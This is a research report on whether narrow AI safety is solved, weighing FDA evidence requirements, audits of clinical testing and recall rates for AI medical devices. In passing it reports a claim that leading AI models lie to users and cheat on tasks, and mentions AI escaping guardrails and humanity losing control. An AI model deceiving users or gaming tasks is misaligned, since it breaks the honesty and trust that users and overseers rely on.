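# Is the safety of narrow, task-specific AI already solved? The evidence from medical AI in use

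## What does it mean to say that narrow AI safety is solved?

A narrow AI system does one task or a small set of related tasks. Examples include a program that checks head scans for bleeding and one that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most such systems learn from examples. For instance, developers give a program many scans that doctors have labelled, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. General-purpose AI, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, takes instructions in ordinary language and will attempt almost any task a user describes.

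Writers define narrow AI differently. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists medical diagnosis as a typical narrow task but also counts generative AI as narrow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to build human-level AI, also classes large language models as narrow. Under that definition, a claim about the safety of narrow AI would have to cover chatbots, whose safety few people would call solved. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses a stricter and more useful definition, which includes only systems that perform a single, well-defined task.

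A narrow system usually comes with a bounded purpose, a stated limit on what the system is for, who may use it, and on whom. Medical regulators call this limit the intended use. The head-scan program's intended use might be to help radiologists decide which adult emergency patients' scans to read first. That would not cover reading a child's scan, or sending an adult home because the program raised no alarm. The program itself may not enforce the limit, since the same calculation will often produce a score for a child as readily as for an adult.

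To call the safety of such systems "solved" can mean at least three things:

- Narrow AI is safer than general AI.
- Engineers can make narrow AI safe with methods they already know.
- The narrow AI in use today is already safe.

The claim that narrow AI safety is solved could mean that narrow AI is safer than general AI, that methods for making it safe exist, or that the systems in use today are safe. The first two could be true without the third. Cars are safer than motorcycles but still kill people, and engineers know how to build a bridge that stands, but bridges sometimes fall because somebody skipped an inspection. Only the third claim concerns what happens to patients, and only records of real use can settle it.

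### Who holds which claim

The claim that narrow AI is safer than general AI has the widest support. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* says briefly, as background, that experts believe narrow AI is safer and less likely to escape its guardrails because its objective is narrower and its setting better defined. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has built a research programme on a similar idea. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed superhuman systems for particular fields, with medicine as a leading example, and argued that they would be easier to align (to keep to the goals people intend) and to contain than one unbounded system. The Star's *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025) quotes him promising specialist models with "virtually no existential risk whatsoever".

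Suleyman was comparing "existential" risks, the ways in which humanity might lose control of its machines, and a diagnostic program that misses one cancer in five poses no risk of that kind. The medical system he describes is also less narrow than a program that reads head scans, since it would handle the full range of diagnosis and help plan care in hospitals. His evidence came from a research system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s diagnostic puzzles, against about 20% for doctors, and had not yet gone into clinical use.

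The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, uses the same standard but is much more worried about medical AI. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* accepts that some AIs might be weak and narrow enough to be "passively safe", just as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was not capable enough to kill anyone. But MIRI thinks a project to build biomedical AI at or above human level would be extremely dangerous. Suleyman and MIRI therefore disagree about whether confining a very capable system to medicine makes it much safer, and neither addresses how often less capable tools harm patients.

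The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turns the comparison into a scale. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence, which puts it in Tier 1, where national authorities would audit it but not require a numerical guarantee. A system strong in two of the properties would need an approved assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. The institute compares this stricter requirement to drug approval, where makers must quantify side effects. An image classifier that matches radiologists would presumably also be in Tier 1. This is an odd result for medicine, because software that helps decide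 who gets a drug would not have to meet the kind of numerical requirement that applies to the drug itself.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, has compared the failures of narrow and general AI for a decade. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) rates failures of narrow AI as moderate, like those of ordinary cybersecurity, and treats only general AI as capable of unrecoverable catastrophe. In *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy explained that people get a second chance after an ordinary failure. For example, the victim of a hacked account gets a new password and a new credit card. This seems right for society as a whole, since a hospital can switch off a bad program. But a patient whose bleed the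 program missed may get no second chance, and the ranking doesn't account for that harm.

Yampolskiy has become more supportive of the claim about known methods. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, he gave the example of a flight-scheduling tool, whose makers can test that it never books a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive. Such a tool has "specific predictable edge cases you can check for", whereas nobody could run through the possible outputs of a machine that does new physics. He would therefore keep narrow tools, such as those for protein folding or for one disease at a time. But the flight scheduler is an easy case, because anyone can write down the rule about dates. Developers turned to learning from examples to detect bleeds because nobody can write a comparable rule for how a bleed looks in every skull and on every scanner.

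Relins and Birks, two researchers at the University of Leeds, make a fuller case for known methods in a paper about policing. Developers of a narrow system must fix the task before they build anything. Labelled examples then define the right answers, and training brings the program's answers closer to them, so the error rate can be measured from the start. A developer can break that rate down by age, sex or ethnicity to see which groups the errors affect. Varying the inputs shows which of them drive a prediction, and this can expose a program that has learned a coincidental pattern in its training data. The output is small, a score or a match, so an organisation can say where the machine's role ends and a person's responsibility begins.

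Relins and Birks also make two claims about AI outside the laboratory. They reason that findings from one deployment carry over to others because the task stays the same, and that regulators and independent auditors can keep up because narrow systems are slow and costly to build, which limits their number. Both claims are factual, and medical AI offers a direct check on them. Relins and Birks do not call the result safe. They say the methods make safety tractable but do not guarantee it for any system, and they point to the record of face recognition and of programs that predict reoffending.

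Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, is careful in a different way. Aguirre's essay on the alternatives to general AI, Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025), calls AI tools "(probably, in principle) manageable" and warns that a tool is not inherently safe just because it is a tool. His comparison is between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. The chainsaw has no will of its own, and it still takes off fingers. (Aguirre's "tools" are a wider class than narrow AI, and include some fairly general systems that only answer questions.)

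It is hard to find anyone who argues for the remaining claim, that narrow AI in use is already safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI come close in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances while preserving access to "current, safe AI applications". They assume these applications are safe and do not defend the assumption. The treaty would regulate new systems by the amount of computation used to train them. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. A typical sepsis model would fall far below the lower limit, however poorly it worked for patients. Scher and colleagues also complain that today's leading models lie to users and cheat on tasks, so by "safe" they can hardly mean more than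 unable to cause a catastrophe.

Others set narrow AI aside without judging whether it is safe. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to ban only the development of the largest general-purpose systems and would leave almost all existing AI legal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) focuses its scope on general-purpose AI. No prominent writer in this debate seems to say outright that the narrow AI now in use is safe. People more often assume this than argue for it, usually while making a different point.

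The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues the reverse. It holds that developers struggle to anticipate every condition of use when they test a complex model, even one that predicts a single outcome. The essay gives this as a major reason why institutions that make consequential predictions about people still rely mostly on decades-old statistical methods. Its example is a sepsis tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, and hospitals used it routinely although no regulator had authorised it.

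An older column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, attributed the danger to users who see a machine excel at one task and assume it is competent at related ones. A diagnostic system may then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) looked instead at the surroundings in which an AI system works. It drew on normal accident theory, Charles Perrow's argument that when the parts of a system interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another, accidents that the operators cannot make sense of will eventually happen. A head-scan program may be simple to describe, but it works within a complex emergency department.

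### Why medicine is a useful test

Medicine offers a way to check these claims against what has happened in practice, and few other fields that use narrow AI keep comparable records. The maker of a medical device must state its intended use, so outsiders can judge the product against that statement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the product may go on sale, by one of several routes that require different evidence. After the device is on sale, its maker announces any recalls, which are corrections or removals of devices already sold, and the FDA publishes reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths in a public database called MAUDE.

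Medicine is also a rather favourable test of the claim that narrow AI safety is solved, because it has trained users, a regulator and a long history of running trials. If narrow AI falls short there, it is unlikely to be doing better in hiring or policing. Success in medicine would tell us less about those fields, because it might be due to the regulator rather than the narrowness of the software.

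The claim that narrow AI in use is already safe depends on the safety of two kinds of system. The first is authorised devices, which a regulator has allowed on the market, by whatever route. The second is tools that clinicians use every day but no regulator has reviewed, such as some risk scores inside hospitals' electronic records. Research journals also describe many models that no clinic has ever used. Researchers can learn from these models' failures what can go wrong, but the failures are not evidence about AI in use.

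### How researchers measure performance

Studies of these systems report a few measures, and it is easy to read too much into any one of them. Suppose a program checks the head scans of 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of whom have a bleed.

| | Program flags the scan | Program does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has a bleed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Patient has no bleed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
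| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though the system is right about 90% of the people in each group, because there are nineteen times as many people without the condition as with it.

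Positive predictive value therefore depends on where doctors use the program. If the same program moves to a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 have a bleed, and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, it will flag 9 people with a bleed and 99 without. Its positive predictive value drops to 8%. Doctors who see eleven false alarms for every true one may well start to ignore the program's alerts.

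Most programs produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more of the 50 bleeds but raises more false alarms among the other 950 patients. To compare programs without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a program scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each patient who has a bleed with each patient who doesn't gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, and a program with an AUROC of 0.95 gives the patient with the bleed the higher score in 45,125 of them.

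The AUROC depends only on the order of patients' scores, so it can hide a serious fault. If a new scanner lowers every patient's score by the same amount, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but fewer patients cross the old cut-off and the hospital misses more bleeds.

None of these measures counts injuries. A radiologist who reads every scan anyway may catch the five bleeds the program missed, so the misses may do little damage. But the 95 false alarms may push another patient's urgent scan down the queue.

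### What "solved" would require

A standard of zero failures would settle the question at once, and uselessly. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker proposed the general rule that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", and predicted that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways a real doctor would not. Very likely they will. But drugs have side effects too, and nobody calls a drug unsafe on that ground alone. A fairer standard asks whether failures stay within limits that people know about, and whether somebody deals with them. It comes to four conditions:

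1. Tests before sale predict performance in use.
2. Performance holds for everyone on whom people use the system.
3. Somebody notices failures.
4. Somebody corrects them before they do much harm.

These conditions can partly substitute for one another. If tests predicted performance perfectly, there would be little need to watch for failures afterwards, and a tool with middling tests but excellent monitoring might be safer than one with the reverse. The conditions also fail in different ways. For example, a good average test result can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose that 44 of the 50 people with a bleed are over 60, and the program finds 42 of those but only 3 of the 6 younger ones. Its sensitivity is 90% overall but only 50% for the younger patients.

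Failures are hard to notice because a missed bleed produces no alarm. Somebody has to compare the cases the program didn't flag with what doctors found later. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how good safety records also lead to complacency, and how local practice slowly departs from written procedure. A fault that causes five more missed bleeds a week adds 260 if it goes unnoticed for a year.

Aguirre writes that a guarantee should consist of a probability that something will happen and "a reason to believe that number". He asks this of AI systems to the degree that they act autonomously. The idea comes from safety-critical engineering, where engineers calculate expected accidents and the average time between failures. They publish the figures in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Future of Life Institute cites US nuclear plants,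 whose operators must put the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. It seems reasonable to ask something similar of a medical program, even one that only advises, when a patient's place in the queue may depend on it.

The imaginary head-scan program misses 10% of bleeds, but that figure is harder to justify than to state. If a test found 45 of 50 bleeds, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Testing 5,000 people with bleeds would narrow the range to roughly 89% to 91%, but only for patients and scanners like those in the test. More data from the same hospital cannot show that another hospital's patients and scanners are similar.

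Two safety engineers, Bloomfield and Rushby, argued in a 2025 position paper that testing is never enough on its own, and that engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties on which safety depends. They want attention to shift from "safe AI" to the safe use of AI, which in a hospital would include the radiologist, the queue and the scanner as well as the program. Nobody can yet fully explain how a neural network that reads scans works. Much of the reason to believe any figure for its safety must therefore come from evidence about how the maker tested the program and what happened to patients once hospitals had it.

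## What must a medical AI device show before it is sold?

In the United States, the evidence a medical device maker needs depends mainly on how much harm the device could do and whether a similar one is already on sale. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Makers in every class must register their products, follow quality rules and report injuries, but the rules on review before sale differ by class. Most AI devices are in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

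### The three routes to market

Class II devices usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The maker picks a predicate, an older device already legally on sale, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The maker of the imaginary head-scan program, for instance, would find an existing program that flags bleeds and compare the two programs' intended uses, technology and test results. If the FDA agrees that they are equivalent, the maker can start selling.

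To get 510(k) clearance, the maker has to show that its program is about as good as one that hospitals can already buy. It may be able to do that by running the program on stored scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. Because clearance depends on this comparison, it does not require prospective testing, in which researchers enrol patients and follow what happens to them. It also does not require new evidence that flagging bleeds in this way helps patients.

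The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence for one device carry over to later devices cleared by comparison with it. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that a maker may even choose a predicate whose manufacturer has voluntarily recalled it.

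A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for De Novo classification and must then show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, often with "special controls", requirements that later products of the type must meet. Those products can use the 510(k) route, so one De Novo decision can lead to many clearances. The FDA created one such type in 2018 for radiology software that both detects and diagnoses suspicious findings, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains.

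Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, which often requires trials.

Very few AI devices have taken the two harder routes. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026, 96% of them with 510(k) clearance.

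| Route | Devices it is for | What the maker must show | AI devices on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II, with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | 1,553 |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 |

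The FDA had last updated the list on 4 September, according to its news log, *CDRH New* (2026). By Mesko's count, the FDA authorised 18 of these devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the listed devices are for radiology, and none uses generative AI, so the list is close to a register of the narrow AI devices that American hospitals may buy. It is probably incomplete. The FDA says it is not comprehensive, and finds devices for it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public documents. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals bought each device.

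### What audits of the evidence found

When the FDA authorises a device, it usually publishes a summary of the maker's case. Windecker and colleagues read the public documents for all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and an explicit statement that no such study had been done for 218 (24%). The documents for the other 180 (20%) gave no information either way.

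A "clinical performance study" could be as modest as running the device on data from past patients, and 193 of the studies were retrospective in this way. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get the device. The documents gave no design for the other 259, more than half of the total. Only 53 of the 903 devices (6%) therefore had a study that an outsider could identify as prospective.

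Retrospective studies can measure a program's sensitivity and specificity on thousands of scans quickly and without risk to anyone. But they cannot show whether radiologists will act on the program's alarms, or how much false alarms will delay other patients. They may also leave out the blurred and incomplete scans that a busy emergency department produces, if the researchers chose only clear, complete ones.

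Even basic results were often missing. Windecker and colleagues found a sensitivity in the FDA's documents for 183 devices, about one in five, and an AUROC for 82. Most of the published scores were high, but a few devices combined a high AUROC with very low sensitivity or specificity, perhaps because of a badly chosen cut-off. The researchers also recorded how many hospitals took part in each study, which would help a buyer judge whether the results might hold at other hospitals, but their article gives no totals. Most of the studies did not report separate results for men and women or for different ages.

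Gaps in clinical evidence may affect safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers later recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study, compared with 2.6% of those with one.

To find out whether medical AI devices had been tested for improving patients' health, Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They used ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers describe a trial before they run it, and could link only 34 devices to a registered trial. Twelve of the trials had posted results, and twelve had led to a journal article. The main measure was accuracy or something similar in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure, such as speed of work, in three. Only three mainly measured patient outcomes, such as deaths, serious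 illness or quality of life. Most of the trials were small, with nine enrolling fewer than 100 people, and companies sponsored 32 of them.

The figure of three devices is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and a summary written at clearance is unlikely to mention a trial that began two years later. They also looked for published studies, but their automated search for the names of products and makers could miss a paper that used another name. Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 devices with prospective studies in a shorter list of devices, which suggests that many such studies were unregistered or had no link in the summary. The true number of devices with evidence about patients' health could be several times higher, but that would still be a tiny share of the 1,357.

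A larger limitation of both audits is that the public sees only part of the evidence. The FDA leaves most of what makers submit out of its public documents, as Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency has said that listed devices underwent "a focused review" of safety and effectiveness, including whether their studies were diverse enough for the intended use. An unpublished test may be excellent, but a hospital cannot examine it. Aguirre's standard for a guarantee was a number and a reason to believe it, and for many of these devices any such reason is in the FDA's unpublished files.

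The FDA's general advice on what to submit is also unsettled. On 7 January 2026 it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Its broader guidance on applications for AI devices has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency hopes to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year.

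### Software that escapes review

The FDA reviews software only if the law counts it as a device. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took several kinds of software out of that category, including programs for hospital administration and electronic patient records. It also took out some clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians decide on a diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, sets out four conditions. Decision support escapes review only if it meets all of them:

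1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or a DNA sequence.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not direct the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

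The head-scan program fails the first condition, so it is a device. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, because its user is not a health professional. The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, since a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. On this view, a sepsis alarm is a device even if it uses only the patient's ordinary records. But the guidance is not legally binding, and the developer has to make the initial judgement about whether its product is a device. Epic's sepsis tool went into routine use without authorisation.

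Under the fourth condition, the same program can count as a device or not, depending on what its developer tells doctors. One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a woman's records, including the written report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The FDA classes it as a device because the developer has not told doctors enough about the inputs, the data and the factors behind each recommendation. With better documentation, the program could go on sale without review. Each doctor would then have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, which the FDA would otherwise have done once for everybody.

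In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single answer. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it offered one specific solution instead of a list of options. The new guidance keeps the rule that a specific diagnosis or directive fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements where only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this change perhaps the most significant in the document and "a bit confusing". *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA gives no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate.

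The FDA's examples give a better idea of where the line now falls:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still treats the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
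| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

These distinctions depend more on the type of data and the urgency of the decision than on the size of the possible harm. An estimate of a patient's chance of surviving a lung transplant could affect whether the patient has one, and a wrong estimate, like a missed bleed, might lead to a death. The FDA reasons that the doctor has weeks to question the estimate, which makes the distinction sensible if doctors do question it. But programs that don't go through review aren't on the FDA's list, so neither audit covers them, and the list doesn't show how many there are or how well their developers tested them.

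### Europe and Britain

A medical device needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the company gets the mark from a notified body, an organisation designated by a national government to check products against EU law. The public has less information about devices there than in the United States. Windecker and colleagues reported in 2025 that Europe had no public list of AI devices and that its general database of medical devices was not yet fully open.

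The EU's AI Act will add requirements to those of the existing device law. The version adopted in 2024 set its duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to begin in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. On either date, a device on sale in Europe in late 2026 did not have to meet these duties to reach the market. Great Britain has its own regulator and product mark but still accepts devices with a CE mark, so one European certificate can serve both markets.

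### Is the evidence in proportion to the risk?

The main defence of the American system is that it requires more evidence for riskier devices. Windecker and colleagues themselves accept that some products, such as software that draws up a radiologist's work list, need no clinical study. Most AI devices also only provide advice to a clinician, who can reject it.

Trials that measure patients' health can also be very large. Suppose that 20% of patients with a bleed on the brain die, and that a program that speeds up the reading of scans would cut this to 18%. A randomised trial would need about 6,000 patients with bleeds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of scans show a bleed, as in the imaginary hospital, researchers would have to scan about 240,000 people. Requiring such a trial of every maker would be unreasonable and might keep useful programs from patients.

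A prospective test of accuracy costs much less than a large trial. A hospital could run the program on 10,000 new patients, about 500 of them with bleeds, without showing doctors its answers, and then compare those answers with what doctors later found. So the cost of large trials cannot explain why so few devices have a prospective study of any kind on the public record.

The audits only partly support the defence. Some of the 218 devices without a study must be simple tools like the work-list programs, but Windecker and colleagues do not separate these from programs that help with diagnosis. It is also impossible to check whether riskier devices had stronger studies, because the documents omit the design of more than half of the studies. The six implanted devices in the audit are a bad sign, because all six came through the 510(k) route even though a fault in an implant can injure a patient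 directly.

There is better evidence that the FDA takes 510(k) review seriously. In late 2025 a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, asked the agency to let makers skip the review for several types of radiology software under certain conditions. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It said it had looked at every device cleared over several years under one product code, which covers a single type of device, and that it had put each application on hold at least partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers had already had a similar product authorised.

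This shows that FDA reviewers find weak tests and make companies deal with them before sale. But experienced makers kept submitting inadequate tests, which is some evidence against the view that engineers can make narrow AI safe with methods they already know. The FDA also doubted that skill at one task carries over to the next. Software that searches a scan for suspicious spots needs different tests from software that scores a spot the doctor has already marked.

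The refusal also weakens the argument that clinicians will catch the errors. The petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice changes that affected a program's safety. The FDA replied that a radiologist often cannot know whether the program is right about a patient until after a misdiagnosis. With a suspicious mammogram, for example, it may take a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, warned that the exemption would let entirely new products into clinics without review, while prospective trials of AI devices were still relatively scarce. The FDA published another notice about the exemption on 16 September 2026, so the April refusal may not be final.

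## How often are medical AI devices recalled, and why?

A maker that finds a fault in a device already in hospitals usually has to fix it and tell the FDA. The resulting recalls give outsiders a first look at how AI devices fared after the FDA authorised them.

### What counts as a recall

Many recalls leave the device where it is. A recall can be a removal, in which the maker takes the device away, or a correction, in which the maker fixes it on site. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* gives repairs, new settings, new labels and warnings to patients as examples. If the imaginary head-scan program started attaching its alarms to the wrong patients' scans, its maker might recall it by sending every hospital a software update, and radiologists might keep using it throughout.

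Makers start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA can order one but rarely has. It sorts recalls into three classes by the harm the fault could do:

- **Class I:** a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death.
- **Class II:** temporary or reversible harm, or a slight chance of serious harm.
- **Class III:** harm is unlikely.

Recall classes run from Class I, the most serious, to Class III, the reverse of device classes, where Class III is the riskiest. Class II recalls make up 88% of all device recalls, Class I 9% and Class III 3%, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

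Recall counts leave out some faults. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a maker has 10 working days to report a correction that reduces a risk to health, but need not report one that only improves performance or fixes a fault unlikely to hurt anybody. A fix also counts as a recall only if the device violated the law, for example because it was defective. The head-scan program misses five bleeds in 50, but if the FDA cleared it with that sensitivity, the misses alone would probably not lead to a recall. Recall figures also exclude software that the law does not count as a device, even if it is in routine use.

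### How many AI devices have makers recalled?

The most detailed count comes from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024 they matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that makers had recalled 60 (6.3%), many of them more than once. They counted 182 recall events, an average of three for each recalled device. Each event is one recall number applied to one device, so a single fault in software built into ten scanner models could count as ten events. Some devices also had far more events than others, so a few products may account for much of the total.

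Some of the 950 devices had been on sale for decades and others for months, so Lee and colleagues estimated how long devices go before their first recall. By their estimate, 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

Ren and colleagues reported a lower figure, 43 of 903 devices (4.8%). Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation, and a quarter within 263 days. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 40 recalled devices among 691 (5.8%), which had 113 recalls in total.

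The counts differ partly because Lee and colleagues covered 47 more devices and about three more months than Ren and colleagues, who stopped at the end of August 2024. At the pace of recalls that Lee and colleagues found, this would explain only about five of the 17 recalled devices that separate the two counts. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team matched recall notices to devices, since a notice about a family of scanners may or may not cover the particular version on the FDA's AI list. A rate of 5% or 6% seems a fair summary, though many of the devices were new when the researchers looked.

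### Do makers recall AI devices more often than other devices?

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reported that AI devices had "about twice the recall rate" of all devices authorised under similar rules. This appears to misread Lee and colleagues, who wrote that 79 of their 182 recall events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, "approximately double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices". That rate is the share of recalls that come early. A group of devices could have twice the usual share of early recalls and still have fewer recalls overall.

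Overall, AI devices do seem to have fewer. Lee and colleagues took their comparison from Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, who followed 28,246 devices cleared through the 510(k) route between 2008 and 2017. A newer study of plastic surgery devices, by Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, also gives a rate for all 510(k) devices, and it is almost the same:

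| Devices | Share recalled | Time on the market |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices (Lee and colleagues) | 6.3% | Varies, often short |
| 510(k) devices cleared 2008–2017 (Dubin and colleagues) | 10.7% | 2 to 12 years |
| Radiology devices in the same study | 16.1% | 2 to 12 years |
| 510(k) devices cleared 2008–2023 (Dhawan and colleagues) | 11.1% | Median 9.6 years |

The AI devices had less time to fail, which accounts for some of the difference. Dubin and colleagues estimated that makers recall 12.6% of 510(k) devices within nine years. The numbers under Lee and colleagues' survival curve, which appear to be percentages of devices still free of recall, imply about 9% for AI devices over the same period. This estimate is rough because few AI devices are nine years old, but it puts the 510(k) rate well below double the AI rate.

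The claim about early recalls is harder to check, since Dubin and colleagues don't report what share of recalls came in the first year. The 43.4% is also somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues had only about a year of follow-up on devices that the FDA cleared in late 2023 and so could find only early recalls of them. Their survival estimates avoid this problem and still show recalls concentrated near the start. In those estimates, 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so the first year accounts for about 40% of the five-year total, compared with about 20% at an even pace. If recalls of ordinary 510(k) devices came at an even pace, about 1.5% of those devices would have one in the first year, less than half the figure for AI devices. Makers may well recall AI devices about twice as often as ordinary ones in the first year and less often after that.

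Early recalls suggest that devices were not tested well enough before sale. A trial in a few working hospitals could often have found the faults that show up within months of clearance.

The low overall recall rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because recall rates depend heavily on what a device does. In *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) studied 193 high-risk devices that had gone through premarket approval. Of these, 35.2% had a serious recall and 10.4% had a Class I recall (Craven, 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices*). Nearly three-quarters of the devices were implants, and almost a third supported or sustained life. A program that reads scans has no implanted battery that can fail, so it would probably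 be recalled less often even if it was mediocre.

It would be better to compare AI software with similar software without AI. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) includes a group of software-related devices, but they were chosen partly by searching recall notices for the word "software". A group chosen this way is bound to have many recalls, so its recall rate can't be used as the normal rate.

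### How many recalls concern the AI?

Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 events (60%) as diagnostic or measurement errors. Another 44 involved a delay or loss of function, 14 a physical hazard and 13 a biochemical one. These categories describe how a device failed, not whether AI caused the failure. A genetic test in *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, for example, produced false positives because the maker had mixed the chemical probes wrongly.

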